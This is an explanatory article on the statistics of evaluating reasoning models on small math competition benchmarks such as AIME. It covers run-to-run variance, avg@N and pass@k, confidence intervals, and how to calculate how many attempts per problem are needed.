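# How many attempts per problem a reasoning model's score on a small competition benchmark needs

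## Why the same model gets different scores on the same exam

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out long working before it answers. Developers and researchers often test these models on high-school mathematics competitions and report the percentage of problems the model gets right. If the same model attempts the same 30 problems twice under the same conditions, the two scores will often differ by several points because the model writes different working each time. Evaluators usually address this by having the model attempt every problem several times and averaging the results. They disagree widely on how many attempts are enough, and on the best-known of these exams the number ranges from one to 64 per problem.

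### The exams

The best-known exam is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the Mathematical Association of America runs every year in two versions, AIME I and AIME II. Each version has 15 problems and lasts three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Evaluators usually combine the two versions, so "AIME 2026" normally means the 30 problems of February 2026. Strong students find the exam hard. Vals AI's *AIME*, a benchmark page from a company that tests models, gives a historical median of 4 to 6 correct answers out of 15.

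Several university contests serve the same purpose. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 problems each for AIME, the February round of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the Brown University contest BrUMO, and 40 for the Carnegie Mellon contest CMIMC. The sizes can change from year to year. The version of HMMT February 2026 in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) has 33 problems, after the removal of those that call for a proof or a construction. AMC'23, drawn from the contest that feeds into AIME, has 40 problems in the version that *TGRL* (2026), a paper on a training method, describes as the common one.

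Larger benchmarks exist, such as MATH-500 with its 500 problems, but the small exams have two advantages over most of them. A program can grade the final answers, and the problems are new each year, so they cannot be in the training data of a model released before the exam. Balunović and colleagues built MathArena, a public platform for testing models, to take advantage of these new problems. They compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human contestants' results to allow for differences in difficulty, and found that most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the older exam than that comparison would predict. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports a more direct sign that training data can include exam problems. Anthropic's Sonnet model, on a low reasoning setting, answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about ten tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one),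 too few to work out the answers. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam.

Even a new exam can be contaminated. Balunović and colleagues found eight of the AIME 2025 problems online in similar form. Still, a competition is most trustworthy as a test just after it takes place, when it offers only about 30 problems.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a number $z$. The software turns these numbers into probabilities proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature, and draws the next token at random. At $T = 1$ it draws from the model's own probabilities. Lower values shift the draws toward more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, sets a default of 0.6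 for reasoning models in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Two papers on training methods, *Residual Advantage* (2026) and *Shuffled OPSD* (2026), use 0.8 and 1.0 respectively.

A reasoning model samples thousands of tokens to solve one competition problem. Vals AI recorded about 10,700 tokens per problem for the model at the top of its AIME table. A token sampled early can determine whether the model tries small cases or sets up coordinates, and the rest of the solution builds on that choice, so separate attempts sometimes reach different answers.

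An evaluator can make the draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator. *Shuffled OPSD* uses the same fixed schedule of seeds for every model version it compares. That makes a result easier to reproduce, but the result is still no more typical of the model than any other draw. Scores can vary even at temperature 0, because rounding on the graphics processors can differ with the other requests the machine is handling, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable.

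A model's ability to solve problem $i$ is best described by its solve rate, $p_i$, the probability that it answers the problem correctly on a single attempt under fixed settings. If the solve rate is close to 1 or 0, the result is the same in almost every run (a run is one attempt at every problem on the exam). Problems in between flip between correct and incorrect from run to run, and each flip changes the score on a 30-problem exam by 100/30, or 3.3 points. One flip changes the score by 3.0 points on HMMT February 2026, 2.5 on a 40-problem set and 0.2 on MATH-500. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of one family of training methods, concludes that a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise, and cites gaps of up to fifteen points between two seeds.

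The definition specifies fixed settings because changing them can change the solve rates themselves. When Dekoninck and colleagues first tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it scored well below Google's own figure. They traced the shortfall to the words "think step by step" in their prompt, which made the model stop reasoning too early. Length limits can have a similar effect. *Residual Advantage* cuts answers off at 12,000 tokens and *Shuffled OPSD* at 38,912. Averaging over more attempts will not remove a difference in scores caused by different settings.

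### A small example

Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of three problems, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Estimated solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 = 100% |
| Problem B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 = 75% |
| Problem C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 = 25% |
| Run score | 66.7% | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7% | |

An evaluator who ran the model only once could have published a score of 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%. The differences come entirely from problems B and C.

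The average over all the attempts is called avg@N. With $M$ problems, $N$ attempts at each, and $x_{ij}$ equal to 1 if attempt $j$ at problem $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\text{avg@}N = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_{ij}.$$

(Many papers use $N$ for the number of problems instead.) Here avg@4 is 8/12, or 66.7%. *Janus-MOPD* (2026), another training paper, averages first within each problem and then across problems. This gives the same number as averaging the four run scores, as long as every problem has the same number of attempts. If one problem has more, pooling all the answers would give it extra weight, which averaging within problems first avoids.

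A different statistic, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the table, pass@4 is 100% because the model got every problem right at least once. Pass@k can also be well above the average score on real exams. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports an avg@16 of 82.29% and a pass@16 of 93.33% for one model.

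The four run scores differ from their mean of 66.7% by 0, −33.3, 33.3 and 0 points. Squaring these differences, adding them up, dividing by three (one fewer than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives 27.2 points. This estimates the single-run standard deviation, the typical distance between one run's score and the model's long-run average on these problems. Averaging four independent runs divides the standard deviation by √4, so avg@4 has a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of about 13.6 points. If someone repeated all twelve attempts many times, the resulting averages would typically land about 13.6 points from the long-run average.

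A standard 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 40% to 93%. If the measurement were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way should contain the long-run average. With only four runs, though, the standard error is itself a rough estimate. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with 3.18, which gives an interval from 23% to 110%, even though a score can't exceed 100%. Twelve answers are too few to estimate the average precisely. The interval also applies only to these three problems, so it doesn't show how the model would do on three others.

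Published scores often carry a "±" that could stand for any of these quantities. *Residual Advantage* reports standard deviations over three seeds and warns that they are neither standard errors nor confidence intervals. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, plots one standard error either way, while Balunović and colleagues report 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data. Vals AI computes a standard error over its AIME runs. In the example above, the same twelve answers could be reported with "± 27.2", "± 13.6" or "± 26.7", depending on the evaluator's convention.

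### How many attempts evaluators make

The evaluations in the next table all use AIME problems from 2024, 2025 or 2026, except Epoch AI's, which uses a mock AIME. Sources not already named include *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, and *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), which gives results for one attempt per problem and for eight. *HippoSpark* (2026) describes a system that feeds a model past experience. It averages scores over independent runs and lists a best-of-5 score beside the average, so it probably uses five runs. *TeamTR* (2026) trains teams of models to work together. The only entry with 32 attempts per problem comes from *Math Reasoning on AIME 24 (Avg@32, Pass@16)* on Wizwand, a site that collects published results.

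| Attempts per problem (N) | Answers needed for 30 problems | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* |
| 4 | 120 | Balunović and colleagues |
| 5 (probably) | 150 | *HippoSpark* |
| 8 | 240 | *A.X K2 Technical Report*, *Residual Advantage*, Vals AI |
| 10 | 300 | Artificial Analysis |
| 12 | 360 | *Shuffled OPSD* |
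| 16 | 480 | *Janus-MOPD*, *TGRL*, Epoch AI |
| 32 | 960 | Wizwand |
| 64 | 1,920 | *TeamTR* |

Vals AI chose eight runs to reduce variance on a very small benchmark, and Balunović and colleagues chose four attempts "to account for stochasticity". These general reasons would equally justify half or twice as many. *TGRL* repeats its entire avg@16 measurement with five seeds, 80 attempts per problem in all, because its authors worried about the variance that remains at 16. The spread of those five averages directly estimates the standard error of avg@16.

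A score labelled only "pass@1" in a results table may come from a single run or from ten, and readers have to check the methods section to find out which. *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes its score as "pass@1 averaged over 8 generations", and Artificial Analysis describes its AIME score as pass@1 with ten repeats. Both are avg@N scores.

### AIME and HMMT in 2026

The top models now get nearly full marks on these exams. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026 that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, about one problem short of full marks on each. MathArena has retired both exams, citing saturation and contamination, and now concentrates on questions from recent research papers. Its number of attempts per problem, N, now varies by benchmark and by model.

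Vals AI has also archived its AIME benchmark, with a top score of 98.13% in April 2026. Artificial Analysis has retired AIME 2025, and the November 2026 version of its index includes neither AIME 2026 nor HMMT. LLM Reference, a site that gathers scores from elsewhere, lists 35 models in *AIME 2026*, with scores from 29.3% to 99.2%. It has no record of who ran the evaluation behind the highest score, so that figure deserves little weight.

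The leading models' scores differ by only a few answers. On Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, GPT-5.2 is first with 99.0% and GPT-5 Codex is second with 98.7%. Ten attempts at each of 30 problems make 300 answers, so the scores correspond to 297 and 296 correct answers, a difference of one.

The exams are still heavily used for smaller models. Dekoninck and colleagues think they remain useful for testing such models and for measuring what a new method adds, and training papers from November 2026 such as *Janus-MOPD* and *Shuffled OPSD* still rely on AIME. Run-to-run variation is a bigger concern for smaller models than for the leading ones, because smaller models solve so many of the problems only some of the time. The best entry in Wizwand's AIME 2024 listing averages 39.1% over 32 attempts, yet its pass@16 is 60.6%. The two figures would be equal if the model solved the same problems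 every time. The gap means that the model solves a good part of the exam in some runs but not in others, while the improvement claimed for a new method may amount to only one or two problems.

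## Deciding what has to be settled

An evaluator who calls a score stable after 16 attempts per problem could mean any of four things: the score is close to the model's long-run average on this exam, it is close to what the model would get on other exams of the same kind, it shows which of two models is better, or a whole leaderboard has stopped changing. These goals need different numbers of attempts, so the evaluator has to choose between them before calculating N. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends fixing the purpose of an evaluation first, because every later decision depends on it.

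### Why the goals need different numbers of attempts

A model's fixed-exam score is its long-run average on exactly these M problems. To estimate it, an evaluator picks a margin, such as two points, and makes enough attempts for avg@N to fall within that margin of the score with high probability. The only source of error is variation from run to run, called prediction noise, which more attempts always reduce. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a paper on training a model for mathematics and code, uses 64 attempts per problem on AIME and similar exams but only four on the much larger MATH-500. It reports that the standard deviation of the averaged AIME 2024 score fell from 1.8 points with 16 attempts to 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64.

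The population score is the average the model would get over all problems of the kind the exam draws on. An estimate of it also contains data noise, the variation from which problems happen to be on the exam, and more attempts do not reduce that noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a 30-problem exam, such a model has a single-run standard deviation of 7.45 points. Going from 4 attempts per problem to 64 cuts the standard error of its fixed-exam score from 3.7 points to 0.9. The same increase cuts the standard error of its population score only from 6.5 points to 5.4, and no number of attempts can bring it below 5.3. Estimating the population score to within two points therefore requires more problems.

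To rank two models, an evaluator needs enough attempts to make the noise small compared with the gap between them, which is impossible if the models are equally good. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, recommends about 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement, since halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. These figures imply scores that vary by only about 1.5 points from run to run, far less than in Miller's case on a 30-problem exam.

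A ranking of 20 models has 19 pairs of neighbours, and it stops changing only when every pair stays in order. The closest pair therefore largely determines how many attempts per problem are needed, and adding models tends to create closer pairs. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends its tests from 11 models to 20 partly to study how the number of models affects the stability of a ranking. The evaluator also needs a rule for turning answers into ranks. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares 72 such rules on 20 models, with 80 attempts at every problem. The true order of the models is unknown, so the paper uses the ranking by average score over all 80 attempts as its reference. Many of the rules disagreed slightly with that reference even when they used all the attempts.

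### Who needs which

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and want to know whether the latest is better than the one before. A fixed exam can often show this because closely related checkpoints tend to do poorly on the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used 500 programming tasks to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. Data noise in the difference between them was only about a sixth of the prediction noise, so averaging over more attempts would have made the comparison much more precise. Wang also warns that a graph of scores during training shows only prediction noise, since every point comes from the same questions. A steady rise could partly reflect which questions are on the test. When developers publish a score for others to reproduce, they need to estimate the fixed-exam score to within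 a stated margin.

Leaderboard readers usually want only part of a ranking. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they extract the structure of a prompt, then redrew the set of prompts at random many times and ranked the models again each time. The last-placed model kept its place in 99% of the redraws, while each of the top two did so in 68% and the middle four in 27% to 48%. A reader could use these data to avoid the worst model, but not to pick the best. Balunović and colleagues handle this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. In their results averaged over four 2025 competitions, GPT-5 ranks between first and fourth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between twelfth and seventeenth.

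A buyer choosing between two models wants to know which will do better on their own work. They need to know which model is better on a population of problems that may look little like the competition problems on last February's AIME. Once a few attempts per problem have removed most of the prediction noise, a buyer learns more from another relevant test than from more attempts at the same one.

### The fixed exam or the population

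*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the fixed-exam score "benchmark accuracy" and the population score "generalized accuracy". The choice between them can change the result of a model comparison. In NIST's analysis of a graduate-level science test, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

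The main argument for the population score is that hardly anyone cares about these 30 problems in particular. Their answers are already known, and a model's score on them matters as evidence of its mathematical ability. Miller therefore treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. Wang accepts the fixed-exam view only where the specific questions matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions or an attempt on a famous open problem. In his example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if both models always repeated their answers, a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because a typical model's count would shift by about five between sets.

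Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, treats the fixed exam as the better target for purposes such as reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty between them wouldn't make the score vary. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also treat the benchmark as a finite population in its own right, and try to estimate a model's accuracy on it with as few queries as possible.

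A second argument for the fixed-exam view is that nobody drew the problems at random. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, describes test items as effectively a sample from a much larger set of possible ones, but also reports that 12.3% of the benchmarks it covers use only items from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% do so in part. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested models on the newest problems from a programming site. They concede that these were all the problems from one period rather than a random draw, which makes the population an idealisation.

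AIME fits the random-draw model no better. AIME 2026 contains every AIME problem of that year, and the people who set it chose the problems to work together as an exam. The usual calculation will overstate data noise if they aim for a similar mix of easy and hard problems each year, because two exams will then resemble each other more than two random draws would. If tastes or difficulty drift over the years, the calculation will understate the noise.

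The population is also unclear. It could be future AIME problems or all competition problems with short answers. In the 2025 results of Balunović and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on AIME and 90.0% on BrUMO but 58.1% on CMIMC. Even a carefully calculated interval around the AIME score would not have indicated the much lower CMIMC score.

These objections are good reasons to treat an interval for the population score as approximate. They don't justify using the narrower fixed-exam interval to support a claim about ability, because that interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Anyone who claims that a model is good at competition mathematics has to allow for that uncertainty, even if only roughly.

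The most direct check is to run another exam. Balunović and colleagues point out that small competitions have long been used to assess people, and they found correlations above 80% between model rankings on AIME, HMMT and CMIMC. These correlations are good evidence that broad differences between models carry over from one competition to another. They are weaker evidence about models with similar scores, because a correlation across many models of very different strength can be high even when closely ranked models swap places. For example, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 on AIME 2025 by 95.0% to 90.8%, but lost to it on HMMT by 88.3% to 92.5%.

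Evaluators sometimes make this choice without noticing. By default, the evaluation program lm-eval reports a standard error calculated by repeatedly resampling the questions. As *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains, this estimates how much the score would change with new questions, whereas running the model again shows how much it changes on the same ones. Another common method pools all the answers as if each came from a separate problem, which gives an interval that is wrong for both purposes. With five runs per problem, Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the same problems. They report results for both cases, which is a sensible default when readers may want either.

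### Why a flat running average proves little

The average score levels off as runs are added, whether or not it is accurate. After 30 runs, the next run has a weight of only 1/31 in the new average, so even an unusual result barely moves it. Plotting the average after each run and stopping when the line goes flat is therefore a common but unreliable way to choose N.

For the model with a single-run standard deviation of 7.45 points, the 31st run will typically land about 7.6 points from the average of the first 30 (slightly more than 7.45, because that average also has error). It will therefore typically move the average by 7.6/31, or 0.24 points, which is almost invisible on a graph. The standard error of the average is 7.45/√30, or about 1.4 points, nearly six times as large. The movements shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N and the standard error in proportion to 1/√N, so the longer the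 evaluator continues, the more the flat line exaggerates the precision. Waiting for a longer flat stretch doesn't help much either, because ten more runs would typically move the average by only 0.7 points, half the standard error.

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) show this happening in the running average of 64 runs of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on AIME 2024. From the fifth run to the tenth, the average stayed between 27.9% and 28.6%, and an evaluator could reasonably have stopped there and reported 28.3%. DeepSeek's official score of 28.9% would have seemed to confirm that result. The average then climbed to 32.8% by run 29 and finished at 31.2%, almost three points above the 28.3%.

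*mmJEE-Eval* (2025), which tests models on questions from an Indian university entrance exam, uses ten runs partly because the average for one model, Gemma 3 27B, levelled off at about that point. Ten runs were plenty for that model because its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.77 points over 32 runs, but they may be too few for models whose scores vary more. On the exam's 2025 questions, the paper gives a "±" of 0.72 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.65 for OpenAI's o3.

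A formal stopping test can have the same weakness. Sarkar counted how many runs it took for the running average to come close to the average of all the runs. Every case passes this test by the last run, because the two averages are then equal, and 48 of his 98 cases passed only then. The result also depended on the definition of "close". With a tolerance of 5% of the long-run average, 80 cases passed before the last run, but with a fixed tolerance of 0.05 units, only 50 did. Sarkar reports both problems as errors in his own analysis.

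An evaluator can avoid these problems by tracking the standard error instead. The table below lists what they have to control for each goal.

| Goal | Quantity to control | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| avg@N is within a margin of the fixed-exam score | Standard error from prediction noise | Margin, confidence level and single-run standard deviation |
| avg@N is within a margin of the population score | Standard error from prediction noise and data noise together | The same, plus the number of problems, the spread of their solve rates and a description of the population |
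| The order of two models is clear | Standard error of the difference between their scores | Smallest difference that matters, both models' results on each problem, and whether the claim extends to new problems |
| A whole ranking stops changing | Chance that any two models swap places | Every model's results on each problem, the ranking rule and the treatment of ties |

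## Calculating the attempts needed for a chosen margin

An evaluator estimating the fixed-exam score can choose the margin and the confidence level, but the single-run standard deviation, s, depends on the model's solve rates on the M problems. Nobody knows those rates exactly, but a small pilot can estimate s well enough to plan the rest of the evaluation.

### From solve rates to attempts

A single answer to problem $i$ scores 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 with probability $1-p_i$, so its average is $p_i$. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

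$$p_i(1-p_i)^2 + (1-p_i)p_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i).$$

This is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, and reaches its maximum of 1/4 if the model solves it half the time.

The variances of independent quantities add up. With N attempts at each problem, the total number of right answers therefore has variance $N\sum p_i(1-p_i)$. Since avg@N is that total divided by MN, its variance is smaller by a factor of $M^2N^2$:

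$$\text{Var}(\text{avg@}N) = \frac{1}{M^2N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(1-p_i).$$

Setting N = 1 and taking the square root gives the single-run standard deviation in percentage points:

$$s = \frac{100}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

The standard error of avg@N is then $s/\sqrt{N}$. An average over many independent answers roughly follows a bell curve, so it lands within $z$ standard errors of the fixed-exam score with a known probability: 90% for $z = 1.645$, 95% for $z = 1.96$ and 99% for $z = 2.576$. For a margin of ε points, $zs/\sqrt{N}$ must be no larger than ε, which means

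$$N \ge \left(\frac{zs}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of attempts needed. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number by 73%, and dropping from 95% to 90% reduces it by 30%.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to individual questions and uses 100 attempts at each. For a single problem, s can be as high as 50 points, so 100 attempts can leave a margin of ±9.8 points on its solve rate. On a 30-problem exam, 100 attempts per problem give the overall score a much smaller margin of at most ±1.8 points.

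### Three models on a 30-problem exam

If a model solves every problem half the time, each $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 1/4, the highest possible value, and s is $100/(2\sqrt{30})$, or 9.1 points. This is the largest s a model can have on 30 problems if its attempts are independent. An evaluator who knows nothing about a model can use 9.1 points to calculate the number of attempts and be sure of making enough.

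*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) uses the same kind of worst-case calculation for pass@k and gives a margin of up to 7.9 points on a 30-problem AIME. The paper adds that the real variance is lower, partly because models often have a solve rate of exactly 0 on the hard problems.

If the solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 1/6, which gives the 7.45 points used earlier. A third model, near the top of the scale, always solves 28 of the 30 problems and solves the other two half the time. Only those two contribute to the sum, which is 0.5, so s is $100\sqrt{0.5}/30$, or 2.4 points.

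The table shows the attempts each model needs at 95% confidence, rounded up.

| Solve rates on 30 problems | Average score | s (points) | N for ±1 point | N for ±2 points | N for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 50% | 9.13 | 321 | 81 | 36 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 7.45 | 214 | 54 | 24 |
| 28 at 1, two at 0.5 | 96.7% | 2.36 | 22 | 6 | 3 |

The bell curve approximation works well enough even for the near-perfect model, even though its results vary on only two problems. By an exact count of the possible outcomes, the average lands within two points of the fixed-exam score 96% of the time with 6 attempts per problem, and within three points 97% of the time with 3 attempts.

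The formula also gives the margin for the usual numbers of attempts. For the evenly spread model, 8 attempts per problem give a margin of ±5.2 points, and 16 give ±3.7. A margin of ±1 point would take more than three times the 64 attempts that *TeamTR* uses.

Each problem needs fewer attempts on a larger exam, because the margin depends on the total number of answers, MN. A model with evenly spread solve rates needs about 6,400 answers for a margin of ±1 point, which is 214 attempts per problem on a 30-problem exam, 161 on a 40-problem exam and 13 on MATH-500.

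### Why the average score is a poor guide to s

The all-at-0.5 model and the evenly spread model both average 50%, but one needs 50% more attempts than the other. A third model that always solved half of the problems and never solved the rest would also average 50%, and a single run would give its fixed-exam score exactly. The reason is visible when the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is written in terms of the average solve rate, $\bar p$:

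$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(1-p_i) = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \text{Var}(p_i).$$

The average score sets only an upper limit on the noise. The noise reaches that limit when all problems have the same solve rate, and falls further below it the more the rates differ. The limit changes slowly over the middle of the scale. Raising the shared solve rate from 50% to 70% lowers s only from 9.1 to 8.4 points.

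In Zhou and colleagues' tests on 99 programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 54.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53.3%. The average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ was 0.087 for Gemini and 0.042 for Claude, so Gemini would need about twice as many attempts for the same margin despite the nearly equal scores.

The pooling method from the previous section ignores these differences between problems. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a paper on training models to reason at length, uses it to approximate the variance of an AIME average as $\bar p(1-\bar p)/(MN)$, which is correct only if every problem has the same solve rate. For the near-perfect model, this formula gives an s of 3.3 points instead of 2.4, and 42 attempts instead of 22 for a margin of ±1 point. The paper also resamples recorded answers within each problem, which allows for different solve rates, so its advice to make at least 64 attempts per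 problem doesn't depend on the approximation alone.

The average score can still give a rough value of s if the evaluator assumes a typical spread. Wang found that solve rates across a benchmark tend to follow a U-shaped curve, called a Beta($\bar p$, $1-\bar p$) distribution, with most problems near 0 or 1. Under that curve the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is $\bar p(1-\bar p)/2$, half of what the shortcut assumes, so

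$$s \approx 100\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{2M}}.$$

On 30 problems, this gives 6.5 points for a model that averages 50%, 5.9 for one that averages 70% and 3.9 for one that averages 90%. For a margin of ±2 points, the three models need 41, 34 and 15 attempts per problem, respectively.

These figures are only for planning. Wang notes that distilled models, small models trained on the output of larger ones, tend to have solve rates that are less concentrated at the extremes, so the rule will put their s too low. But it overstates s by a factor of 1.2 for Gemini and 1.7 for Claude, the two models that Zhou and colleagues sampled at a low temperature of 0.3.

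Lowering the temperature tends to reduce the variation between attempts, and so the number of attempts needed, but Miller advises against it because it changes what is being measured. In one of his examples, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its solve rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, for an average score of 66.7%. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so its score no longer varies between attempts, but it gets every question with a solve rate above 1/2 right and scores 75%.

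### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts at a problem are independent and have the same solve rate. Separate random draws from an unchanging model meet both conditions. Zhou and colleagues note that a model provider could break them by returning stored answers to repeated questions or by changing the service during the evaluation. They did not check for either in their data.

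Stored answers would distort the calculation most. If every attempt after the first returned the stored first answer, 16 attempts would contain no more information than one. All the attempts at each problem would agree, so the evaluator would estimate s as zero and report the score as perfectly precise.

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months, with the model version, prompt and temperature fixed. Its performance showed no long-term trend, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the average scores. Together, the cycles moved the score by about 14% of the full scale from peak to trough. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as the likely cause, since providers may run models in cheaper ways when demand is high.

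That result covers one task and one older model, so a reasoning model on AIME might show much smaller swings or none. If its scores do swing, 64 attempts made in one afternoon will precisely estimate that afternoon's average but may miss the long-run average. Spreading the attempts over different days and hours gives some protection against this without requiring more attempts.

The formula also assumes that results on different problems are independent. Wang explains that this holds for the seeds that control sampling but not for the seeds used in training, because retraining a model can change its results on many problems at once. The formula therefore gives the precision of one trained model's score, but it can't measure how much the score would change if the developer retrained the model by the same method.

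If the scores of many runs on a 30-problem exam have a standard deviation well above the 9.1-point limit, the answers within a run must be correlated or the settings must have changed between runs. With only a handful of runs, the standard deviation can exceed the limit by chance.

### Estimating s from a pilot

A pilot lets the evaluator estimate the solve rates instead of assuming them. It needs at least two attempts per problem, because a single attempt doesn't show whether the model would get the same result again. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 880 coding tasks and five planned runs of each. If the model gets the same result on a task every time, one run per task gives the exact average over all five, but the evaluator can't tell from that run that the average is exact.

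The procedure has five steps:

1. Make $n$ attempts at every problem, using the settings planned for the final score.
2. For each problem, calculate the share of right answers, $\hat p_i$, and then $\frac{n}{n-1}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$.
3. Add these values over all the problems, take the square root and multiply by $100/M$. The result is the estimate of s.
4. Calculate $N = (zs/\varepsilon)^2$, round up, and make the remaining $N - n$ attempts at every problem.
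5. Estimate s again from all N attempts, with $N/(N-1)$ in place of $n/(n-1)$. If $zs/\sqrt{N}$ is still larger than the margin, calculate N again and continue.

The pilot answers count towards the final average, so none of the work is wasted.

The factor $n/(n-1)$ corrects a bias. With few attempts, the observed share $\hat p_i$ tends to be more extreme than the true solve rate. For instance, with two attempts at a problem the model solves half the time, the observed share is 0 or 1 in half the cases. On average, $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, so without the correction, calculating from a two-attempt pilot would give only half the attempts needed. Zhou and colleagues use the same corrected estimate.

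Suppose a pilot with four attempts per problem on a 30-problem exam gives these results:

| Right answers out of 4 | Number of problems | Corrected variance per problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.250 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 30 | | 3.583 |

The average score is 77 out of 120, or 64.2%. The estimate of s is $100\sqrt{3.583}/30$, or 6.3 points, so the margin after four attempts per problem is ±6.2 points. For a margin of ±2 points, the formula gives 39 attempts per problem, so the evaluator runs 35 more. Without the correction, it would give 29. If the estimate of s rises to 6.8 points after all 39 attempts, the margin is ±2.1 points and the evaluator needs six more attempts per problem, for a total of 45.

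With two attempts per problem, the estimate requires only a count of the problems on which the attempts disagree. Each of these adds 0.5 to the sum, and the others add nothing. Ten disagreements on 30 problems give an s of 7.45 points.

### How far to trust a pilot

An evaluator could also estimate s directly by taking the standard deviation of the run scores, as in the three-problem example at the start. Both methods are correct on average, but the direct estimate is much less reliable because four runs provide only four scores, too few to estimate their spread precisely. The problem-level method measures the variation among attempts at each of the 30 problems separately and adds up the results, so it uses 30 small measurements instead of one.

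Coincidences between problems also affect an estimate made by comparing run totals. The model may happen to do well on several unrelated problems in the same run, or its successes and failures may happen to cancel out. These coincidences average out over many runs but dominate the estimate when there are only a few. The problem-level method leaves them out because it treats the problems as independent.

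The next table shows how much this matters for the evenly spread model, which really needs 54 attempts for a margin of ±2 points. Each range contains the calculated N in about 95% of pilots.

| Attempts per problem in the pilot | N calculated problem by problem | N calculated from the run scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 to 79 | 0 to 268 |
| 3 | 36 to 70 | 1 to 197 |
| 4 | 40 to 67 | 4 to 166 |
| 8 | 45 to 62 | 13 to 122 |

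A two-run pilot analysed problem by problem is more reliable than an eight-run pilot analysed only by each run's overall score. Two runs have the same overall score about one time in eight, and an evaluator who looked only at those scores would then conclude that the model doesn't vary at all.

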